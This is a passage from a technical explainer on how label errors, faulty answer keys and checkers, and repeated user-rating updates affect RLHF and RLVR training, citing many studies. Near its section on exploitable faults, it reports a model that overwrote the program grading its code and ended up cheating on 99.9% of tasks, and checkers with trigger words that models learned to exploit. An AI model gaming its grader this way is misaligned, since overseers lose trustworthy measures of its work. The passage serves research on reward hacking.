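$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, labeling errors don't reverse a preference for A, but they multiply its distance from 50% by $1 - 2e$. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, an 80% preference looks like a 65% preference, so the distance falls from 30 points to 15.

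The developer can make up for this with more labels. The random error in a measured share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so recovering a lead that has shrunk by a factor of $1-2e$ takes roughly

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

times as many. That is about 1.6 times as many if 10% of the labels are wrong, 4 times at 25%, and 25 times at 40%. The estimate is most accurate for close decisions. For the 80% preference above, the exact figure at a 25% error rate is nearly six times.

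Disagreement among raters gives a rough estimate of the error rate $e$. If every comparison had one right answer and raters made independent mistakes, two raters would agree with probability $1 - 2e(1-e)$. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would then mean that about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the developer would need about 2.2 times as many comparisons as with perfect raters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement at 60% to 75%, which corresponds to error rates of roughly 28% to 15%. Some disagreements are differences of taste, and treating those as errors overstates the error rate.

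When labels are plentiful, randomly flipping some of them mostly shrinks the gaps between the reward model's scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if flips reduce an 80% preference to 65%, the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.62. The better answer still scores higher, and with a KL penalty the smaller gap moves the language model less. Flips do more harm when labels are scarce, because they don't cancel out and they leave the reward model with more accidental errors that training can exploit.

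### Mistakes that favour one kind of answer

More labels don't help when the mistakes all point the same way. Take a short answer that careful raters would prefer 80% of the time to a longer one. Hurried raters might be so impressed by length that they record the wrong winner in 60% of such cases. The formula then gives

$$0.6 + (1 - 1.2) \times 0.8 = 0.44$$

The longer answer now wins most of the comparisons. Another million labels from the same raters would only make the 44% estimate more precise, and the reward model would learn the wrong ranking with greater confidence.

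A milder bias can do harm without reversing any comparison. If raters slightly favor longer answers, the reward model learns to do the same, and the language model can then raise its score by writing longer answers, whether or not they are better. Persuasive wrong answers like those that fooled people in Wen and colleagues' experiment would lead to the same kind of error.

Duan and colleagues measured this problem on the hard examples in a benchmark called RM-Bench, where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. An ordinary reward model trained on 40,000 comparisons picked the better answer only 33.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 76.4% on the easy examples. Its scores on the hard examples had a correlation of 0.49 with answer length.

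### Estimates for public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many labels are wrong in five public datasets. It uses Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a trained classifier's predictions and flags labels that look implausible.

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Labels flagged | Estimated share wrong |
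|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1,702 of 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 1,013 of 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 5,957 of 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 125,334 of 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 169,809 of 355,456 | 47.8% |

These figures count suspicious labels that nobody confirmed by hand as errors. The low figures may be underestimates, because a classifier trained on a dataset doesn't flag a bias that runs through all of it.

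The two high figures probably overstate how many labels are wrong. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were random mistakes, a developer would need about 500 times as many labels as with perfect ones, and the data would be nearly useless. The figures are more likely high because Pan and colleagues studied ratings of single answers, while HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred. A good answer that lost to a better one counts as rejected, and a classifier that judges that answer alone may flag the label even though the rater was right. The estimates still show that datasets differ enormously in how well their labels fit this kind of training.

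### Stopping early and staying close

The easiest remedy is to stop before quality starts to fall. In the invented example, stopping at $d = 1$ with the poorer reward model preserves a gain of 0.4 that would be gone at $d = 2$, but it can't produce the gain of 1.0 that better feedback would have made possible. Pan and colleagues limited their reinforcement learning runs to 20 steps to avoid overoptimization.

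Deciding when to stop training requires some reliable judgements, but far fewer than training a reward model does. If raters compare the current model with the starting one 400 times, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a drop to 45%, provided the raters can tell which answers are better.

A KL penalty automatically has much the same effect as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the model settle closer to its starting point but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from it. They warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

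The penalty can also limit improvement when the labels are poor. Coste and colleagues trained a language model against single reward models that had learned from data with 25% of the labels flipped. A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization also held back much of the improvement. A weaker penalty was enough when they combined several reward models.

### Combining several reward models

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with open models. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had trained on human preferences, and the language model had 1.4 billion parameters. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, with different random starting values and a different data order for each. The proxies' scores tended to be similar for familiar answers and to differ for strange ones.

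The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. The paper also tests two more cautious rules. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest of the five scores, and uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

Suppose five models give one answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.8, and all five give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 1.8 to 1.5, only because of the 4.8. The second answer ranks higher by lowest score, 1.5 to 0.9, and also under the penalty for disagreement with $\lambda = 0.5$, 1.5 to about 0.7.

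In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were correct. With 25% of the labels flipped, the improvement was as much as 70% to 75%. The two cautious rules did not lead to overoptimization in either case, but the plain average did when labels were flipped.

Overoptimization was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.01. That penalty worked without noticeably reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2. Disagreement among the five models shows why the cautious rules helped. With noisy labels, disagreement grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the language model was trained against the average score, but rose by only about 20% when training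 penalized disagreement. Using four models gave most of the benefit of using five.

These results suggest that an ensemble helps when labelling errors are random. It offers much less protection against a bias in the data, because all five models learn from the same labels. If the raters favoured long answers, all five models will score long answers higher, and neither the lowest score nor the variance will reveal a problem. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so their experiment didn't test this case.

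### Making better use of the labels

Other methods are meant to get a better reward model from the same data. Duan and colleagues propose BNRM, which builds each score from hidden factors and pushes most of them towards zero, so that incidental features such as length have less influence. In their tests, BNRM trained on 1,000 comparisons matched an ordinary reward model trained on 20,000 on one benchmark. With 40% of the labels flipped, it did about as well as an ordinary one with 10% to 20% flipped. It also reduced the correlation between score and length on the hard RM-Bench examples from 0.49 to 0.12, without any information about which answers were too long.

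The evidence that this produces better language models is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two models against BNRM and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. They report that the average score of one, a version of Llama 3, rose by 6.57 points, but the eight changes in their table average 0.17 points. The model improved on five benchmarks but lost almost 12 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. For the other model, based on Llama 3.1, they report an average gain of 12.15 points, but the individual results average 7.5, and most of that gain comes from a single quiz benchmark. In a small blind test, two experts preferred this second model in 51% of cases and its starting version in 31%.

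A developer can also discard labels that look wrong. Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, does this for answers rated individually instead of in pairs. It compares each label with the reward model's predictions for answers of similar meaning. A low label matches poorly if the predictions for similar answers are high. The method leaves out the data with the worst matches, and the share it leaves out equals the estimated share of wrong labels.

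Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in three fairly clean datasets and tested the reward models on untouched ratings. Their method, SelectiveRM, reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The benefit was smaller when they used the reward models to train a language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its share of safe answers rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on one set of harmful requests and from 21.7% to 26.8% on another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the errors form a consistent pattern.

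A small set of trustworthy labels offers a way to detect such patterns. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use clean labels for 5% of the data to estimate how likely each of the remaining labels is to be wrong. CleanRM allows a different error rate for each answer, and separate rates for good answers marked as bad and bad answers marked as good. It then changes the training loss so that the errors cancel out on average. If both rates equal $e$, and $\ell(1)$ and $\ell(0)$ are the ordinary losses for a good and a bad rating, the corrected loss for an answer marked as good is

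$$\tilde{\ell}(1) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(1) - e\,\ell(0)}{1-2e}$$

At $e = 0.25$, the corrected loss for an answer marked as good is $1.5\,\ell(1) - 0.5\,\ell(0)$, and the loss for an answer marked as bad swaps $\ell(1)$ and $\ell(0)$. A truly good answer is marked as good three quarters of the time and as bad one quarter. Averaging the two corrected losses in those proportions gives exactly $\ell(1)$, the loss the developer would have used with a perfect label. This works only if the estimated error rates are right, and the larger weights make each label count for more, so the developer still needs many labels.

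Each reward model was scored on how much of the variation in the true ratings it explained. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average rating.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on noisy labels | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

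CleanRM had to let the error rate vary across the dataset. With a single rate for the whole dataset, it scored only 0.100 on HelpSteer. It did not need many clean labels. On UltraFeedback, with 20% of the other labels wrong, its score stayed above 0.47 even when clean labels made up only about 1% of the data.

Correcting the labels also led to safer language models. When Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against the reward models, it gave safe answers 79.4% of the time on one test with CleanRM, compared with 66.5% with ordinary training on the noisy labels. On another test, the shares were 51.5% and 28.7%. The comparison doesn't include the model's scores before training, so it can't show whether the noisy labels made the model worse than it had been.

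The errors in these tests were also artificial. Pan and colleagues created them using a reward model trained on the clean data, and real raters may make mistakes that are harder to predict. Their main comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on the clean 5% alone, so it is unclear how much the noisy labels contributed. Like SelectiveRM, CleanRM doesn't yet handle comparisons between two answers, which RLHF usually uses. It also depends on the clean labels being correct. For a dataset of 100,000 ratings, 5% means 5,000 careful judgements, and if the people who make them share the other raters' biases, the correction will leave those biases in place.

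## Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

The answer keys and tests used in RLVR can reject a right answer, as when the key lists "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", or accept a wrong one, as when a faulty program passes incomplete tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors and found that answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while tests mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

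### The learning threshold

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a checker with a single number. If it rewards a share $T$ of right answers and a share $F$ of wrong ones, then

$$J = T - F$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one whose rewards don't depend on correctness, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones.

To see what this does to GRPO, suppose the model answers a question wrongly with probability $p$. The average reward is then

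$$q = T(1-p) + Fp = T - Jp$$

and the rewards have a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Right answers earn $T$ on average and wrong ones earn $F$, so in a large group their average advantages under GRPO are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{T-q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{F-q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

When $J$ is positive, right answers have a positive advantage and become more likely. When $J$ is zero, both advantages are zero on average and the model drifts. When $J$ is negative, the signs swap and GRPO trains the model towards wrong answers.

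The speed depends on $p$ as well. The gap between the two advantages is $J/\sigma$. The update shifts the log-odds of a wrong answer by an amount proportional to this gap times $p(1-p)$, because GRPO needs both right and wrong answers to compare. Converting log-odds back to a probability brings in a second factor of $p(1-p)$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the probability of a wrong answer changes at the rate

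$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\left[p(1-p)\right]^2$$

A checker that rejects 10% of right answers and passes 40% of wrong ones has $J = 0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$. If half of the model's answers are wrong, the average reward is 0.65, $\sigma$ is about 0.477 and $J/\sigma$ is about 1.05. With a perfect checker, $J/\sigma$ would be $1/0.5 = 2$, so the faulty checker slows learning to about 52% of its full speed. This is close to the rule of thumb in *Rate or Fate?* that halving $J$ doubles the number of steps.

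The rule overestimates speed later in training. Once only 5% of the model's answers are wrong, training with the same checker is 33% as fast as it would be with clean rewards, because the checker's errors keep $\sigma$ high when clean rewards would be nearly uniform.

On this account, errors change how fast the model learns but not its final accuracy, as long as $J$ stays above zero. The result assumes that errors are random given whether an answer is right, that the model already gets the question right occasionally, and that training has no KL penalty. With a penalty, the model settles where the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A lower $J$ leaves it closer to where it started, so random errors also lower its final accuracy.

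### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the test suites' results as correct and flipped some at random to set the error rate. Each run made two passes through the data, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty, and they repeated each setting five times. The starting model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

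| $J$ | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Training with a checker slightly worse than a coin toss, with $J$ just below zero, destroyed almost all of the model's ability to solve the problems. Part of that collapse may be due to the length limit. A deteriorating model tends to write answers that exceed it, and the training software gives those answers no reward, which lowers $J$ further.

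The claim about final accuracy is less well supported. Every run with a positive $J$ was still improving when training stopped, so nobody knows whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

In the two runs at $J = 0.3$, passing wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. One reason, according to the formula, is that a checker that rejects many right answers gives few rewards on a question the model gets wrong 87% of the time, so $\sigma$ is small and each reward has more weight. In large groups, the model would learn about 2.3 times as fast as with the checker that passes 70% of wrong answers. The speedup is smaller in groups of eight, because the strict checker rewards no answers in nearly three quarters of them.

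In other experiments, the harm from random errors ranged from trivial to severe. Gupta and Joshi describe one by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That experiment used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, but omitted the usual limit on update size. Restoring the limit in a short run recovered about 6 points. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping the rewards of whole groups had little effect up to a rate of 15%, whereas flipping 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO probably explains the difference, because it gives a lone mistaken reward a large advantage, while a flip that rewards a whole group of wrong answers has no effect.

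### When random rewards seem to work

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. This appears to conflict with the idea that $J = 0$ produces only drift, since random rewards should then teach a model nothing. The first version of the paper also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label and 13.8 points from rewarding the correct format alone.

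They attribute the effect of random rewards to the way GRPO keeps updates small. The algorithm compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops pushing once the ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2%, while the limit for a token at 90% would be 108%, so it never applies. Random rewards push every token up and down equally often, but the upper limit blocks more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so what the model already tends to do becomes more common.

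One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math happened to be useful. The model often works through a problem by writing Python code without running it, and it gets more answers right when it does. Spurious rewards raised the frequency of this "code reasoning" from 65% to over 90%. Lambert, a co-author, notes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that accuracy on MATH-500 rose along with it. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other families of open models, which lack a habit that helps in this way. According to the lay summary of *Spurious Rewards*, the gains need not involve any new reasoning skill.

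An alternative to the clipping explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the model was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the same work, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model could not have seen. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics contest. Others argue that the clipping effect is too weak to matter, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that training on random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made reasoning worse.

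The cause remains unsettled, but none of the explanations involves the model learning from the random rewards. Almost any reward can look useful when a Qwen model is tested on an old benchmark. This is a concern because, of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

### Wrong labels that were right

The 24.1-point gain from incorrect labels is a separate problem, because those labels should have been worse than random. Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many of them were correct. Shao and colleagues had taken the labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers that did not match the official key. But the key sometimes listed only one of several valid answers, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

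In a first sample of 20 "incorrect" labels, 8 were correct. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with those lists, and used GPT-5 to catch equivalent answers that the software had missed. They removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems. A final manual check of 100 problems found no correct labels, which puts the error rate below about 3%.

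They retrained the same model on the cleaned set of wrong labels. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics contest. In the original work, the gap on MATH-500 was only 5 points. Training on the wrong labels also did no better than rewarding any answer that put its result in the required box, and on some tests it did up to 5.6 points worse. Much of the original gain therefore probably came from learning the format.

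The labels were the model's own mistakes, so it matched them easily. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels. Its answers became less varied and shortened by 5% to 24%, depending on the share of wrong labels.

The losses were larger when the model had several attempts. Zhu and Kang measured pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Training on correct labels raised it at every $k$. After training on wrong labels, the model beat its starting version only at $k = 1$, and even then the two were about level on MATH-500. With more attempts, it fell as much as 6.1 points behind the starting version. Some problems that it could once solve in a few attempts, it no longer could.

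Random labels did far more damage. Zhu and Kang gave each problem a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as its answer, and the model ended between 6.7 and 27.8 points below its starting version, even though they stopped the run early. This is compatible with the gains in *Spurious Rewards*, because the reward there was random and didn't depend on the answer. With random labels, only an answer that happens to match the label earns a reward. In a group of 16, a single accidental match has an advantage of about +3.9, so the model may have learned to guess numbers instead of working out the problem.

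### Errors that people made

Artificial errors may be worse than those in real datasets, or just different, so Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset of plain-English questions that a model answers by writing database queries. The model is rewarded if its query returns the same result as a reference query written by a person.

Researchers drew 600 training examples at random. One of them or a colleague proposed a correction where needed, a second person checked it, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 of the 600, or 62%. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions separately, and tested them on questions that another group had already cleaned. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version.

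This is the best evidence that ordinary human mistakes in an answer key matter, because the two training sets differed only in the corrections and the models were much larger than in most such studies. But it comes from a single task with an unusually bad key, and the models trained on the same 600 examples ten times. The comparison is also between two trained models, so it shows how much worse the results were with the errors than without them, but not whether training on the original BIRD examples made any model worse than it was before.

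### Why an average can mislead

A dataset with many wrong keys can still have a high average $J$. On a question whose key is wrong, the checker never rewards a right answer, so $T = 0$ and

$$J = 0 - F \le 0$$

If the model never produces the answer in the key, $J$ is zero and the question contributes nothing. If it sometimes does, $J$ is negative. Suppose 20% of the keys are wrong, and on those questions 30% of the model's wrong answers match the key. With perfect checking elsewhere, the average is

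$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-0.3) = 0.74$$

That looks healthy, but GRPO is training the model towards a wrong answer on a fifth of the questions, and more training makes it worse on them.

The model can still improve overall because what it learns from one question carries over to others. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, give a condition for this. Let $\rho$ be the share of wrong keys and $\gamma$ a measure of how far an update on a sound question also helps on a question with a wrong key. If sound and wrong keys push the model equally hard, the right answer gains ground early in training even where the key is wrong, provided that

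$$\rho < \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

With full transfer ($\gamma = 1$) the limit is 50%, and with $\gamma = 0.25$ it is 20%. A model that already understands the subject should therefore tolerate more errors than one that learns each question separately.

An experiment by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, shows how strong the transfer can be. It reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that only wrong answers to them were rewarded. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though its average $J$ was better, at 0.4 compared with 0.2 for the Qwen model.

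### How much error a model can tolerate

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar divide. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, in seven combinations of model and subject, and replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers replaced, most combinations performed about as well as with none replaced. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did noticeably worse from 50% upwards.

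On mathematics, the Llama model's training reward hardly depended on the share of wrong answer keys. The model fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones, which suggests memorisation. Its written reasoning often did not support its final answer, even when that answer was right.

These findings appear to conflict with those of Zhu and Kang, who saw measurable losses at 20% to 30% and no safe level. Both groups used the model's own mistakes as wrong keys, so the type of error doesn't separate them, but much else does:

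| | Rahman and colleagues | Zhu and Kang (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Training questions | Usually 2,048 | 12,769 |
| Selection | Questions the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts | Questions the model had answered wrongly, with labels rechecked |
| Scoring | Average of 16 sampled answers | The model's single most likely answer |
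| Main comparison | Up to 90% wrong keys | 100% wrong keys |

Rahman and colleagues added their errors to a set of unusually informative questions, and this selection could matter a good deal. When the model gets a question right only some of the time, GRPO has right and wrong answers to compare. A match between the model's answer and the original key also makes it less likely that the key was already faulty.

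The disagreement is partly about what counts as a small loss. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, training with 10% wrong labels lowered scores by 1.5 points on average, and 100% lowered them by 9.8. Linear interpolation gives a loss of a little over 3 points for 30% wrong labels. One reader may consider that close to clean training, and another may consider it a measurable penalty. Neither result supports the idea that label quality hardly matters or shows that a few wrong keys ruin a model.

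### Worse than clean training, or worse than before

Far fewer experiments support the claim about degradation, which concerns the second comparison. Yang and colleagues make both distinctions at once. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions and distinguished wrong keys that the model could reproduce from those it could not. The first kind were wrong answers that the model had just given, and the second were text that it was unlikely ever to write. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests.

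| Share of wrong keys | Accuracy when the model can't reproduce them | Accuracy when it can |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Only one of the ten runs ended below its starting score. In that run, 90% of the answer keys were wrong, and the model could reproduce the wrong answers. Wrong keys that the model can't reproduce mostly just waste questions. Even when 90% of the keys are wrong, 80 questions still have correct ones. That is apparently enough to train on, since Rahman and colleagues raised a small Qwen model's MATH-500 score by about 30 points with only eight.

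Part of these gains comes from correcting the format of answers, which almost any training does. A model fresh from pretraining often fails to give its answer in the form the checker expects. Qwen2.5-7B began at 4.8% on MATH-500 in Lv's experiment, which can't be a fair measure of its mathematical ability. A model could therefore lose some reasoning ability and still score above its starting point. Zhu and Kang's pass@k results suggest that this can happen.

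Noisy rewards may also harm abilities outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that a Llama model's score on ARC-C, a school science test, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 with noisy mathematics rewards. In Yang's experiment, scores on three tests outside mathematics stayed well above their starting levels, except in the same run at 90%.

### Faults the model can exploit

All the errors discussed so far are either random or tied to particular questions. Others depend on features of an answer that the model can learn to produce, so $J$ changes as the model learns. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it passes every answer containing a certain word. If 1% of wrong answers contain the word, $J$ is 0.99. If training raises that share to 99%, $J$ falls to 0.01, even though the checker hasn't changed.

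Egashira and colleagues built checkers like this for arithmetic problems, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of problems solved fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because using it earned too little reward.

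Models have found faults in real tests as well. In one experiment, a model could overwrite the program that graded its code. It tried this early on, failed and stopped, but later succeeded. By the end, it cheated on 99.9% of tasks and solved 1.2% honestly. Such cheating took hold most readily when honest rewards were scarce, as they are when problems are too hard for the model. In another experiment with a similar loophole, only two of eight models learned to cheat.

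Training with weak tests doesn't always degrade a model. The original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, passed about 15% of the programs that stricter tests rejected. Training with the original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged, and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps. The faults were scattered across tasks, so the model couldn't learn a single way to exploit them.

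### Correcting for errors

CleanRM's correction for wrong ratings has a counterpart in RLVR, which works if errors are random and the developer knows how common they are. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the observed reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - F}{J}$$

For the checker with $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.4$, the corrected reward is $+1.2$ for a pass and $-0.8$ for a failure. A right answer then averages $0.9 \times 1.2 - 0.1 \times 0.8 = 1$, and a wrong one averages $0.4 \times 1.2 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$, as they would with a perfect checker. When $J$ is small, dividing by it makes the corrected rewards very large and training becomes erratic.

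A second version needs only the share of right answers that the checker rejects, $1 - T$. It gives each passed answer a weight of $1-T$ and each failed one $-T$, here $+0.1$ and $-0.9$. The average weight is zero for right answers and $-J$ for wrong ones, so the update still points in the right direction. The developer can estimate the rejection rate during training by having a small language model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers.

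Either correction has to come after GRPO normalises the rewards, because normalisation would cancel any simple rescaling and leave the update the same as with no correction.

The second version worked well on artificial errors. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% with a checker that rejected answers because of their format. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. In another study, simply getting a second opinion on every rejected answer and rewarding those that passed added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by about 6%.

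This kind of correction doesn't work when answer keys are wrong. With half of the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang gave the second version the true error rate, and it did no better than ordinary GRPO. Neither did four other modified algorithms, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. On BIRD, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on examples whose errors had been fixed. A single error rate for the whole dataset doesn't identify which questions have wrong keys, and the updates on those questions push the model in the wrong direction.

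Yang and colleagues try to find those questions during training. Their method, Online Label Refinement, records the model's most common answer to each question. If that answer stays the same and its share of the attempts keeps rising, the method uses it to replace the key. When half the keys were wrong answers that the model could reproduce, the method raised average accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9%, and the replacement answers were right more than 90% of the time. When 90% of the keys were wrong, it restored accuracy only to 25.1%, roughly where the model had started. The method relies on the model's most common answer being right, so it should fail on questions that the model consistently misunderstands.

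Further training before RLVR can also help. Rahman and colleagues took a small Llama model, continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, and fine-tuned it on solutions with the reasoning written out. The model then improved under RLVR with 70% of the answer keys wrong, while the standard instruction-tuned Llama of the same size did not. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning helped much less.

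The remaining option is to repair the answer keys and tests. Auditing 16 sample programs per MBPP task was enough to find the weak test suites, and fixing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs. Repairing BIRD took more work because a second person had to verify every correction.

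## Repeated updates from user ratings

Conversational replies can't be checked against an answer key, so a developer who wants to keep improving a chatbot after its release needs people's judgements, and the cheapest ones come from the chatbot's own users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a model that plays invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

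After the public launch, Meta repeated the same cycle for each version. It released a model and logged millions of conversations, including users' thumbs-up reactions and whether they wrote back within ten minutes. It filtered the logs, removed near-duplicates and gave a sample to paid annotators, who compared pairs of answers. It fitted new reward models to all the comparisons it had so far and used them to train the next version. It then ran an A/B test, giving randomly chosen users either the new version or the current one, and compared how much the two groups used the product over a week. The new version's conversations supplied the data for the next round.

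Repeated updates from user ratings can harm a model if the reward model has too little data on the newest answers, or if users' quick reactions outweigh more careful judgements.

### Comparisons that go out of date

Anthropic encountered the problem of outdated comparisons early. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that their reward models were least reliable for high-scoring answers, and suspected that they had too few comparisons between good answers. In each round of updates, they asked crowdworkers to compare answers from their best current models, added the results to the old comparisons, fitted a new reward model, and trained a new language model instead of continuing to train the last one. RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, which would have narrowed the new data, so they gave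 the workers several snapshots of the model at once.

Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter models with identical settings to test whether newer comparisons were more useful. One model used about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The other used the same number, split equally between comparisons from early models, models with best-of-n sampling, and models that had already been through RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model, and since the datasets were the same size, its advantage came from the answers that the raters had compared.

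The final reward model had trained on pairs of answers from both early and newer models, yet it was less accurate on the newest pairs. It picked the preferred answer in 74% of the pairs from early models and 67% of those from the newest, probably because the newer answers were both good and closer in quality.

Meta followed a similar routine for Llama 2, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a week as the typical interval between rounds at both companies. Touvron and colleagues (2023) warned in *Llama 2* that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless it is trained on the latest model's answers, but they did not measure the effect. Nie and colleagues later did, by testing reward models from four dates in late 2024 on batches of comparisons from the same four dates. The figures below are the percentage of pairs on which the reward model agreed with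 the annotators, so guessing would score 50%.

| Newest data in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

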